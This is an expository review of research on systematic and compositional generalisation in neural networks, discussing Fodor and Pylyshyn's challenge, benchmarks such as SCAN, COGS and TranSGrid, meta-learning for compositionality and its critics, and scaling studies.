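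Fodor and Pylyshyn have a good reply to the version of this view in which a word's meaning changes from sentence to sentence. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" expresses the same relation throughout. If word meanings changed with every sentence, the inference would be invalid, and understanding a word in one sentence would not prepare anyone to understand it in the next. Saying that the meanings are merely similar would not help unless someone could say what sort of similarity keeps the inference valid. However, the reply does not show that each word must have its meaning independently of all the others, because "slower than" could depend on its links to "faster than" and "speed" and still make the same contribution to every sentence about turtles.

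## How systematic generalisation is tested in behaviour

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about capacities, which nobody can observe directly. Evans's test instead checks whether a speaker who has met a new name in one sentence understands it in others. Russin and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers now test networks in a very similar way.

An experimenter takes a language with known rules and divides its sentences into two sets. The network trains on one set, together with the correct interpretations. The test set contains combinations that the training set lacks, although all their parts occur there. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, write the interpretation of an expression with parts $c_1, \dots, c_K$ as

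$$f(c_1, \dots, c_K) = g(\phi_1(c_1), \dots, \phi_K(c_K)),$$

where each $\phi$ interprets one part and $g$ combines the results. In Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates, $K$ is 2. Suppose the experimenter withholds Fa, Gb and Hc. The other ninety-seven sentences still include every name and every predicate, so a learner can work out the missing three from them. A learner that has only memorised the ninety-seven has no answer.

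### Hadley's three levels

How much a test demands depends on what the training set leaves out. Hadley (1994) distinguished three levels of systematicity, and Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) use them to classify current tests in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. Suppose a network trains on five sentences: "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Carla", "Carla sees Ann", "Dora sees Ann" and "Ann knows that Bill sees Carla".

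| Level | Test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Bill sees Ann | Only the combination. Bill has already occurred before the verb, and Ann after it. |
| Quasi-systematicity | Ann knows that Carla sees Bill | Carla and Bill have new positions inside the embedded clause, but simple sentences have shown each of them in the same role. |
| Strong | Ann knows that Bill sees Dora | Dora has never been the one seen, in any kind of sentence. |

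Hadley considered the strong level closest to what people do. His review of the networks of the time found none that matched human systematicity.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017) returned to the question with more modern networks in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from thirteen words, and the network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "run around left after jump twice" works like this:

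1. "After" reverses the order, so the actions for "jump twice" come before those for "run around left".
2. "Twice" repeats an action, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP.
3. "Around left" puts a left turn before the action and does this four times, which gives LTURN RUN LTURN RUN LTURN RUN LTURN RUN.
4. The full translation is JUMP JUMP LTURN RUN LTURN RUN LTURN RUN LTURN RUN.

An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks and divided the commands in three ways.

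In the random split, the networks trained on 80% of the commands, and the best one translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Training on just 4% of the commands was enough for a score of about 93%. But even a training set with 2% of the commands contained every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", each appearing eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues therefore suspect that the random split requires only weak systematicity.

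The length split trains a network on commands that need up to 22 actions and tests it on commands that need 24 to 48. Vegner and colleagues think that succeeding on this split requires at least quasi-systematicity. Lake and Baroni's best network scored 20.8%. The same network reached 60.2% when they made it continue to the correct length, so some of its errors came from stopping too early.

The added-word split is closest to Evans's test. The network trains on all the commands for the other verbs but sees "jump" only as a one-word command, and must then translate "jump twice", "jump around left" and so on. This requires strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses. The best score was 1.2%. When Lake and Baroni ran the same test with "turn left", the best network scored 90.3%. They attribute the difference to the outputs seen in training. A left turn also occurs in the translations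 of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen it combined with other actions, whereas it had only seen JUMP alone.

Success with "turn left" was also strangely inconsistent. One network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

### PCFG SET and COGS

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) tests networks on PCFG SET, a set of instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "repeat reverse K L M" means reversing the letters to get M L K, then repeating the result to get M L K M L K. Instructions can be nested without limit. In the systematicity split, four pairs of operations never occur side by side in training, although each operation occurs in other combinations. Vegner and colleagues class this as a test of weak systematicity. In the productivity split, the network trains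 on instructions with up to eight operations and must then carry out longer ones. This requires at least quasi-systematicity and perhaps sometimes strong systematicity.

Hupkes and colleagues also tested whether networks build their answer to an instruction from their answers to its inner parts. They compared a network's answer to a whole instruction with its answer when they made it process the inner parts separately first. A transformer that got 92% of ordinary test items right gave the same answer both ways only about 54% of the time. So a network can get most instructions right without consistently building its answers from the parts.

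COGS, which Kim and Linzen (2020) introduced in *COGS*, is closer to natural language. The network reads an English sentence and must write its logical form, a formula that states who did what. The logical form of "A cat smiled" is

$$\text{cat}(x_1) \text{ AND } \text{smile.agent}(x_2, x_1).$$

This means that there is a cat, $x_1$, and an event of smiling, $x_2$, and that the cat does the smiling. The numbers are the positions of "cat" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from zero.

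The test covers 21 kinds of new sentence. Most are lexical, with a familiar word appearing in a sentence pattern that the network has seen with other words. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the network must then interpret it as an object. Kim and Linzen included objects of embedded clauses because Hadley's strong level requires them. The remaining kinds are structural, meaning that the sentence pattern itself is new. For example, the training set has "Noah ate the cake on the plate" but no subject with such a modifier, and the test set has "The cake on the table burned". Others nest clauses or phrases more deeply than any training sentence.

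Vegner and colleagues think all the COGS cases require strong systematicity. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases more modestly, as learning to fill fixed templates. The two views are compatible, because a word can appear in a position that is new for it within a familiar template. SLOG, a later extension of COGS, adds 17 kinds of new sentence, and Vegner and colleagues consider it a convincing behavioural test of strong systematicity.

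| Test | Level required | Best original score |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | weak | 99.8% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | at least quasi-systematicity | 20.8% |
| SCAN, "turn left" added | strong, without embedding | 90.3% |
| SCAN, "jump" added | strong, without embedding | 1.2% |
| PCFG SET, new pairs of operations | weak | 72% |
| PCFG SET, more operations | at least quasi-systematicity | 50% |
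| COGS, all new kinds of sentence | strong | 35% on average, with structural cases near zero |

Hadley's levels do not predict how well networks score. Networks did better on a test that nominally requires strong systematicity ("turn left") than on one that requires the weak kind (new pairs of operations). The levels describe how a word's positions in the test differ from its positions in training, which is only one of the things that make a test hard.

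These scores are now dated. They come from small networks trained from scratch on one artificial language, and later methods, including MLC, did much better on some of the splits. Still, the networks tested on COGS did far worse on the new kinds of sentence, where they averaged between 16% and 35%, than on an ordinary test with new sentences of the familiar kinds, where they scored 96–99%.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

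A network can pass such a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that a network can translate most SCAN commands phrase by phrase, without keeping track of what it has already written. To check this, they removed the connections that feed a network its previous output. The simplified networks still scored 100% on the random split and 91–92% on "turn left", where they outscored the intact ones.

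Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task, so that the network had to write a command for a given sequence of actions. Four left turns can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the network must use what it has already written to know whether "twice" should follow. On the reversed task, the simplified networks fell to 51–61% on the random split and 17–19% on "turn left". High scores on these two SCAN splits are therefore weak evidence of a general ability to combine parts. The simplified networks also did poorly on other splits of the original task, staying below 18% on the length split and below 3% on "jump".

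Psychologists have had the same problem with animals. Vegner and colleagues describe a task in which an animal sees two items that are either the same or different and must choose another pair with the same relation. Some animals solved it by responding to how varied the items were, without comparing relations.

Failures can also mislead, because a model can lose marks over the notation a test uses. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) examined how much of the difficulty of COGS came from the way it writes meanings down. COGS writes every variable as an "x", an underscore and a number. The "x" and the underscore never vary, so deleting them leaves the meaning unchanged, but it raised a transformer's score from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared in training only as an isolated word. Wu and colleagues suggest that the transformer had learned to write an "x"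 after a comma, where "x" appeared about ten times as often as the most frequent name, and so tended to write one where a name belonged.

The numbering of variables caused more trouble. The numbers are word positions, so a deeply nested sentence needs higher numbers than any in the training set. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, which added high numbers but no deeper nesting. Scores on deeper nesting then rose from near zero to well above the best published results. Kim and Linzen had anticipated part of this objection. They found that only 0.5% of the errors on deeper sentences had the right structure with wrong numbers, whereas in 90% the output ended too soon. But a network that has never produced such long outputs would be expected to stop too soon, and the longer examples remedied that as well.

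Wu and colleagues tested a transformer on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", in which the subject has a modifier. They varied the positions of modifiers in the training data by moving some modified objects to the front of their sentences and scattering the filler word "um" through others. This raised the transformer's score from 0% to about 20%. Adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised it much further, up to 83%, but besides varying the positions, this gives the network examples of subjects with modifiers.

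Wu and colleagues put most of these changes into a new version of the test, ReCOGS, and also replaced the position numbers with random ones. An answer now counts as correct if consistently renaming its variables gives the expected meaning. Networks no longer score zero on any part of the test, but ReCOGS is harder overall than COGS. The old numbers had also helped the networks by giving them a cue about which word a variable stood for.

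Sometimes the training data do not determine the right answer. A learner that has seen modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that subjects cannot have them, since real languages do treat subjects and objects differently. Likewise, the training data in SCAN's added-word split do not show that "jump" is a verb like "walk". Lake and Baroni tried to address this by adding some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. Adding eight commands raised the score to only 38%, while adding 32 raised it to 88%. Bastings and colleagues trained their networks differently and got 88–99% with eight added commands. So the networks needed some evidence of how "jump" behaves, but how much depended on how they were trained.

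Training details also matter for COGS. Wu and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues, who raised the overall score from 35% to 81% by changing how the network represents word order and how long it trains. All nine models Wu and colleagues list, including the improved one, still scored zero on modified subjects, so the changes helped with new positions for words but not with new sentence patterns.

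Vegner and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Sun and colleagues in which different tests of systematic generalisation did not rank models in roughly the same order. This suggests that the tests don't all measure one ability, so a claim that one model generalises more systematically than another may hold on one test but not another.

### TranSGrid: when the parts interact

In SCAN, "twice" has the same effect on every action, and the command names the actions to perform. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that such tests leave out much of what makes combining familiar parts difficult. In their test, TranSGrid, the network is given two six-by-six boards of digits and must write a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. The ten kinds of move shift the digits along a row or column, swap a row or column with its neighbour, or rotate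 a two-by-two block. Any sequence that produces the target board counts as correct.

The moves interfere with one another. Here is what happens to a small piece of a board if one rotates the left block clockwise, then the right block clockwise, and then the left block back again:

$$\begin{matrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\end{matrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{matrix}4&1&3\\5&2&6\end{matrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{matrix}4&2&1\\5&6&3\end{matrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{matrix}2&6&1\\4&5&3\end{matrix}$$

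The 4 and the 5 moved and then returned to where they started, so the first and last boards alone don't directly show that they moved. Qi and colleagues wrote twelve short routines of this kind and included up to three of them in many of the TranSGrid problems.

They trained seven transformers, with 0.96 million to 88 million weights, on 30 million examples whose solutions took one to nine moves. An ordinary test set came from the same generator as the training data, but its solutions took up to twelve moves. The table gives the largest model's results, first for a single answer and then for eight candidate answers, at least one of which had to work.

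| Problems | One answer | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, hardest part (9 to 12 moves) | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant in which moves hardly interact | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant that supplies all moves but the last | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The gap between the ordinary test set and TranSGrid remains for problems with no more than nine moves, so length does not explain it. Every model solved fewer than 40% of the problems with two of the built-in routines, though only about a tenth of those problems were longer than the training examples.

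To limit interactions between moves, Qi and colleagues chose moves that act on separate parts of the board, keeping the number of moves the same. This almost closed the gap for the largest model. Evidently, the larger models could handle individual moves and string them together, but had trouble when one move altered the effect of another.

The variant with explicit goals gives a less clear result. With eight candidates, it brings scores nearly back to the level of the ordinary test set, but with a single answer it closes only about two fifths of the gap. Qi and colleagues' claim that it roughly restores scores therefore holds only for eight candidates. The network also has to find just one move, and eight guesses are much more likely to include the right answer when it is one move than when it is a sequence of ten. As Qi and colleagues point out, the network must still work out what the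 supplied moves do to the board, but the comparison cannot separate the benefit of knowing the plan from the benefit of having fewer moves to write.

TranSGrid also may not measure systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. It tests whether a network can use familiar parts to reach a goal. This ability matters in practice, but a network could score low even if it understands each new combination well. Similarly, many people know every move of a Rubik's cube and can follow any sequence read out to them, but cannot solve the cube because they lack a method for finding the right sequence. Nobody would conclude that their grasp of the moves is unsystematic.

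### From small models to large ones

Experimenters who train a small model from scratch have a great advantage because they know everything in its training data. If "jump twice" is not in the training set, it is new to the network. A large language model's training data may well include the test combinations already, a problem that Xu and colleagues call combination leakage. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models whose training the experimenter controls.

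Small models can thus show whether a given kind of network, trained in a given way, generalises to combinations that are certainly new. A success disproves the claim that no such network can generalise this way, and a failure shows that a near-perfect score on familiar kinds of sentence does not guarantee that it will. But a failure is weak evidence about models trained on far more varied data. SCAN's training data contained "jump" only as an isolated label, whereas a large language model's training data contains the word in countless sentences. Results from small models also show no reliable trend with size. Kim and Linzen made their transformer five times larger, and its performance on COGS did not improve. On TranSGrid, the smallest model solved 16% of the problems, and a model about ninety times its size solved 55%.

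Xu and colleagues propose a test for large models that needs no unseen combinations. They show the model all sixteen examples of a rule that turns a string of four letters into a grid of sixteen cells, and ask for a program that reproduces them. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the cells. A program that uses this structure needs eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, for a total size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that lists the examples needs sixteen entries, each with four letters and sixteen cells, for a total size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. They convert the size into a score from 100 for the compact table to 0 for the list, with a penalty for errors.

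OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled one row of the grid. When each letter controlled four randomly placed cells, it scored less than 1, although its programs made almost no mistakes. Their average size was 318, which means the model had nearly always just listed the examples. A test based only on the programs' outputs would have given them almost full marks. The method is still limited, because a model that writes a compact program might not follow the same rule when it answers directly.

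## Meta-learning for recombination and the dispute over its success

SCAN's added-word split is hard for a network that has seen "jump" only on its own. In ordinary training, every word keeps the same meaning, so a network can do well by storing the meanings in its weights, and it never practises using a new word. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a network that practice through meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), which trains it on a long series of small artificial languages in which the same words keep changing their meanings. They wrote that their results "successfully address" Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. They found that the network does not behave systematically, and they argue that it would not explain systematic thought even if it did.

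### How the training works

Each episode has its own language, with 14 study examples and their answers, and 10 queries. A program randomly generates the language's grammar. Four words stand for colours, and three are functions that rearrange or repeat the colours next to them. For each function, the program chooses whether it takes one or two arguments, whether an argument can be a phrase or only a single colour word, and the pattern in which the arguments appear in the output.

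Lake and Baroni kept one grammar out of training and used it to test both people and the network. They varied which word had which meaning. This is one possible version:

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | red, green, blue, yellow | dax → RED |
| fep | repeat the preceding colour three times | dax fep → RED RED RED |
| blicket | put the preceding colour on both sides of the following one | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
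| kiki | swap what comes before with what comes after | dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |

Learners never see the middle column. They have to work out the meanings from the examples, and "zup" appears in these only once, by itself, as "jump" does in SCAN. One of the queries is "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep":

1. The study examples include "wif blicket dax kiki lug", with the answer BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. This shows that "kiki" swaps whole phrases, so the query divides into "zup blicket wif" and "dax fep".
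2. "Zup blicket wif" gives YELLOW GREEN YELLOW.
3. "Dax fep" gives RED RED RED.
4. "Kiki" puts the second phrase first, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW.

The answer has six colours, although no study example has more than four.

The network receives the query and all the study examples as one long input. If $x$ is the query, $y$ the right answer and $S$ the study examples, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

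$$p_\theta(y \mid x, S)$$

over 100,000 episodes. An ordinary network has no $S$ and learns $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. In MLC, "dax" may mean red in one episode and be a function in the next, so storing its meaning in the weights is useless. The network can only succeed by learning how to get meanings out of $S$. It also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples themselves, an easier task that turns out to help.

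The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no added symbolic machinery. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it reads the examples of a new language and answers at once. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that researchers had underestimated networks because conventional training neither rewarded this kind of generalisation nor let them practise it.

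### People and the network on the same test

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 learned each function from two examples and then saw examples that combined functions. The examples stayed on the screen during the test, so participants didn't have to remember them.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
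| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

Someone making the first kind of error treats "fep" as another colour, while someone making the second answers RED BLUE to "dax kiki lug".

The network's figures in the table come from sampling answers from the probabilities it assigned. When Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer instead, the average of ten training runs was 92.9%, and the best run, which they called "perfectly systematic", got every query right. The same transformer trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples got nothing right in any of ten runs.

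The resemblance to people is partly built in. For a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the right answer with the output of a procedure that imitates the two human errors, and they chose that proportion to match people's accuracy. It is therefore unsurprising that the network scores about 80% and makes both errors. More interestingly, roughly the same queries were hard for the network and for people (the correlation was 0.79 over ten queries). But a symbolic model that had the right grammar and made the same kinds of error predicted people's answers just as well.

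The network had a clearer advantage in a second experiment, in which 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. After training on some participants' guesses, it predicted the others' guesses much better than the symbolic model did. It was less flexible than people on a task it had not trained on. Lake and Baroni report in the paper's supplement that people usually assume a new word has a new meaning, but do so less often when they have seen counterexamples. People followed this assumption in 68% of cases, while the network followed it in 98%, regardless of the counterexamples. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC must train a network for the kinds of generalisation it will have to make.

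### SCAN and COGS with changing meanings

To apply MLC to SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the verbs and directions in each episode, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in another. Words such as "twice" kept their meanings. For COGS, they shuffled 406 common nouns among themselves, and did the same with names and some kinds of verb. The table compares MLC's error rates with those of the same transformer without meta-learning.

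| Test | Without meta-learning | With MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" added | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, familiar words in new positions | 6.08% | 0.87% |

These are large improvements, but swapping the meanings of "jump", "walk" and "run" during training gives the network evidence that the three words are interchangeable, evidence that SCAN's original training data lack. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that they assume broad word classes, and suggest that a learner could find them from the contexts in which words occur. The results therefore show that a network can learn to use a new member of a known class from one example, but not that it could discover which class the word belongs to.

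MLC did not help with SCAN's length split or with the three new kinds of sentence structure in COGS, where the error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to a lack of productivity, which they consider largely separate from systematicity. That explanation fits the length split and the two kinds of COGS sentence with deeper nesting. It fits the third kind less well, because a sentence like "The cake on the table burned" is neither long nor deeply nested and only puts a familiar kind of phrase in a new position.

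Lake and Baroni acknowledge that although a test query may be unlike the study examples in its episode, the episode as a whole has to be like those in training. They also say that the network cannot output a symbol that was not in its vocabulary from the start, and that they had not tried the method on the full complexity of natural language.

### New queries in the same language

The claim of perfect systematicity rests on ten queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas took the version of the published network trained only on correct answers, because it generalised best. They kept the grammar and the study examples, generated 100 random query strings and tested each with every assignment of words and colours. The network answered 51 of the strings correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

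The 24 strings with mixed results are the best evidence against systematicity. A network that always gets a string wrong may have learned a consistent but incorrect grammar. But if it gets the same string right or wrong depending on which made-up word stands for which colour, the grammar cannot explain the difference, because it has not changed.

Goodale and Mascarenhas closely examined one string, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" in the vocabulary above. It differs by one word from "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", one of the original ten queries, which the network had answered correctly. The right answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. Across 4,320 assignments of words and colours, the network's answers were as follows, first with the study examples in their original order and then with them shuffled.

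| Answer | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46% | 64% |
| Allowed only by a second reading | 24% | 22% |
| Not allowed by any reading | 30% | 14% |

On the second reading, "blicket" applies to everything after it, so the answer begins and ends with red. Goodale and Mascarenhas count these answers as acceptable, which raises the network's score to 70%, or 86% with shuffling. But the study examples rule out this reading, because it would make "wif blicket dax kiki lug" mean GREEN BLUE RED GREEN, and the example gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. The lower scores are therefore the right measure of whether the network used the evidence it had. The original query could not have revealed the mistake, because its answer is six yellows on both readings.

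Accuracy on this string also depended on the colour assigned to the word that appeared only on its own in the examples. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Colours were assigned at random during training, so yellow should have been no harder than green.

### Rules of unfamiliar length

In another experiment, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the number of times "fep" repeats a colour. Every function in training had produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat it nine times or just once, and failed even to copy such answers from the study examples.

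The failure at nine is another case of the known difficulty with long outputs. Length cannot explain the failure at one, since a function that repeats a colour once leaves it unchanged. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks on different mixtures of lengths. One network, trained on shorter and longer functions but none that produced four colours, could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. Another, trained on equal numbers of functions of each length, had trouble generalising at all.

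The supplement reports a more favourable result, which appears compatible with these. Lake and Baroni found 26 functions that had never occurred in training, and the network learned them with over 99% accuracy. All 26 produced sequences of eight colours, a length that training had covered, so the network could apparently learn new arrangements of a familiar length but not new lengths.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, retested the published network on the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had used to monitor training. On the three worst, it answered 41%, 52% and 54% of the queries correctly. In the worst case, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only example containing the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", but other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so the meaning of "twice" could be deduced.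 These three languages were not typical, as an average run scored about 95% on the whole set. Woydt and colleagues also used the version that had learned to imitate human errors, so some of its mistakes were intended.

They also found that, ignoring which words name which functions, 179 of the 200 languages have a combination of functions that had already occurred in training. The 95% score is therefore weak evidence that the network can handle new combinations. This objection does not affect the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni made sure that no training grammar matched the test grammar under a different assignment of words and colours.

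### Do people fail in the same way?

Defenders of MLC can point out that people got a fifth of the queries wrong too. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should hold people and networks to the same empirical standards, and that people often use heuristics where a symbolic system would follow a rule. It would be unfair to call the network unsystematic for errors that people also make.

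Nobody has tried the new strings on people, however, as Goodale and Mascarenhas admit. They strongly suspect that people would do better than MLC, and think it is up to MLC's proponents to find out. People's results on many of the 100 strings are hard to predict, because a tired participant could easily misread an instruction of six made-up words. But it is hard to imagine a person failing in some of the other ways MLC does, such as learning to repeat a colour three or five times but not four, or understanding an instruction much better if a word in it means green than if it means yellow.

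Brenden Lake privately suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that they shuffle the study examples, in case the original order happened to be difficult. Shuffling helped, as the table shows, but accuracy still differed greatly between colours, at 76% for red and 41% for yellow. The study examples were also shuffled during training, so the network should have been able to handle any order. Neither Lake nor Baroni seems to have published a detailed reply.

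The language models of the time were even more sensitive to order. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave their test to GPT-4, which got 58% of the queries right when the examples and queries were ordered from the shortest answer to the longest, and 14% when the order was random. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result shows how much a single score can depend on how a test presents its examples.

### MLC on grid puzzles

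Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, tried MLC outside language. Their puzzles show coloured objects on a ten-by-ten grid. In each episode, one change depends on an object's shape, another on its colour and a third on whether it has a certain neighbour. For example, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip over, and objects with a grey neighbour might grow upwards. The network is given two examples of each change alone and two of each pair combined. It then has to predict the result when all three apply, as they do to a green L-shaped object with a grey neighbour.

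A network with 5.7 million weights got 78% of the test puzzles exactly right. It averaged 87% across four ways of splitting the puzzles into training and test sets, each of which kept the three-way combinations in the test out of training. Three general-purpose language models from 2024 and early 2025 scored below 3%, but they had not practised on these puzzles, whereas the small network had trained on more than 80,000 episodes. A much larger model that specialised in grid puzzles went from below 1% to 78% after extra training on the study examples from the test.

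MLC therefore works on more than strings of words, but within similar limits. Every individual change in the test had appeared in training. When Mondorf and colleagues left out the examples of paired changes, the average fell from 87% to 21%. The network was evidently much better at combining three changes when it had seen examples of pairs than when it had seen each change only separately.

### From behaviour to explanation

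The evidence still supports a modest version of the behavioural claim. With enough practice on similar languages, a standard network can learn new words from a few examples and combine them about as accurately as people do, at least on the ten queries that both have answered. Russin and colleagues read Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument as predicting, among other things, that networks without a symbol system will fail to match people on tasks that require recombination. MLC is evidence against that prediction, unless the trained network contains a symbol system. But the results on the new queries contradict the stronger claims that the network is perfectly systematic or generalises as people do.

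Goodale and Mascarenhas consider behaviour irrelevant anyway, because the challenge was to explain why minds have no arbitrary gaps. Their experiment with the missing length shows that MLC does not explain this, because the same kind of network, trained by the same method, developed a gap when its training data had one. Fodor and McLaughlin had made the same complaint about Smolensky's networks, which a designer could wire to be systematic or not. Whether an MLC network has gaps depends on the program that generates its training languages, which Lake and Baroni wrote as a set of symbolic rules.

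Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, accept much of this. They note that networks show such abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, which they take to include natural language and computer code. In their view, symbols remain useful for describing the problem a mind has to solve, while networks may better explain how it does so. They conclude that systematic behaviour alone is no longer good evidence that the process is symbolic. This claim is weaker and more defensible than the claim that networks have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

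Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, looked for an explanation by examining the internals of a small transformer that had learned a similar task with 98% accuracy. They identified components that track each colour word's position in the query, and showed that disabling them destroys this information later in the network. This explains how one network recombines words, but leaves open why learners in general should end up with such a mechanism.

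People may become systematic through experience. Chalmers had asked connectionists to show that normal development reliably produces systematic networks, and MLC suggests how it might. Lake and Baroni propose that children get better at combining words through practice, since they constantly meet new words and must use them right away. They cite evidence that preschool children can combine functions in ways that infants cannot, though this may be due to either learning or maturation. However, Irie and Lake knew of no successful network that had learned from the kind and amount of experience a child has. Without such a network, MLC shows that practice can make a network more systematic, but it doesn't show that people become systematic this way.

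## What scale, varied data and reasoning add in larger models

MLC trains a small network on thousands of languages designed to give it practice in recombination. Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, which isn't designed to teach this. At first, making models larger seemed to help little with new combinations. In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) had models with up to 540 billion weights translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. When the models were trained further on this task, larger ones did no better on new combinations and sometimes did worse, according to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023). Larger models learned more from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with extra training still beat them.

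A bigger training run usually has more weights, more examples and more varied combinations all at once. Later experiments varied these separately.

### Covering the parts and varying the combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built families of tasks from a stock of modules, each a grid of weights. To make a task, they added up the grids of a few modules, each with its own strength, and used the sum as the weights of a small network. They then trained a second network to produce the small network's output from an input and a description of the task. Sixteen modules give 560 different sets of three, and the number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules per task.

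Redhardt and colleagues trained plain layered networks, without attention, on some tasks and tested them on others. Training on more tasks improved results on the held-out ones, as did adding units and layers, provided there were enough data. When each task used up to three of sixteen modules, the networks accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the right answers. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

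They also proved that such a network can reproduce a whole family to within an error $\varepsilon$, with a number of units on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M,$$

where $M$ is the number of modules. Doubling the stock from 16 to 32 therefore at most roughly doubles the units, whereas a network that memorised every set of three would need room for almost nine times as many. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist. When gradient descent will find them is an open question.

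Success also depended on which tasks were in the training set. Every module had to appear, and the modules could not be split into groups that never combined with each other. If modules 1 to 8 combine only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, different sets of modules can give the same answers on every training task but different answers on tasks that mix the two groups. The data then do not determine which answers are right. Scores also fell when some modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

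Size alone does not always help. In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles, transformers with 25 million weights did no better on new combinations than those with one million. But the training set stayed at 100,000 examples, so the larger networks may have lacked the data to benefit. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer gain from size in language models. After training on 100 suitable two-step examples, a model with 4 billion weights solved 17% of new two-step problems in at least one of 64 attempts, and one with 32 billion solved 25%. With only one-step examples, or with random two-step ones, models of every size solved none or almost none. Even the largest model solved less than 3% of problems with three or four steps.

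Images make it easier to separate the variety of training data from its quantity, because an experimenter can control every combination of attributes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape. Training covered six of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, so each colour appeared with two shapes. The networks were almost perfect on these six. On the other three, accuracy fell by 27 to 95%, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17%.

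Four times as many pictures of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy still fell by 60 to 80%. But this version of the test was harder than it looks, because each colour appeared with just one shape. If everything red is square and everything green is round, the two labels always vary together, so nothing in the data shows which label is for colour and which is for shape, and adding more red squares doesn't change that.

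Training on more varied combinations did improve accuracy on the rest. Networks that had trained on less than a tenth of the combinations were at chance on the others. With a quarter to three quarters of them, accuracy was 60–80%. Beyond that it exceeded 90% on most datasets, but less than a quarter of the combinations were then left to generalise to. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test set. They prove that two combinations per colour and per shape would be enough if the network represented each picture as a colour vector plus a shape vector, but their networks came close to representing pictures this way only after much more varied training.

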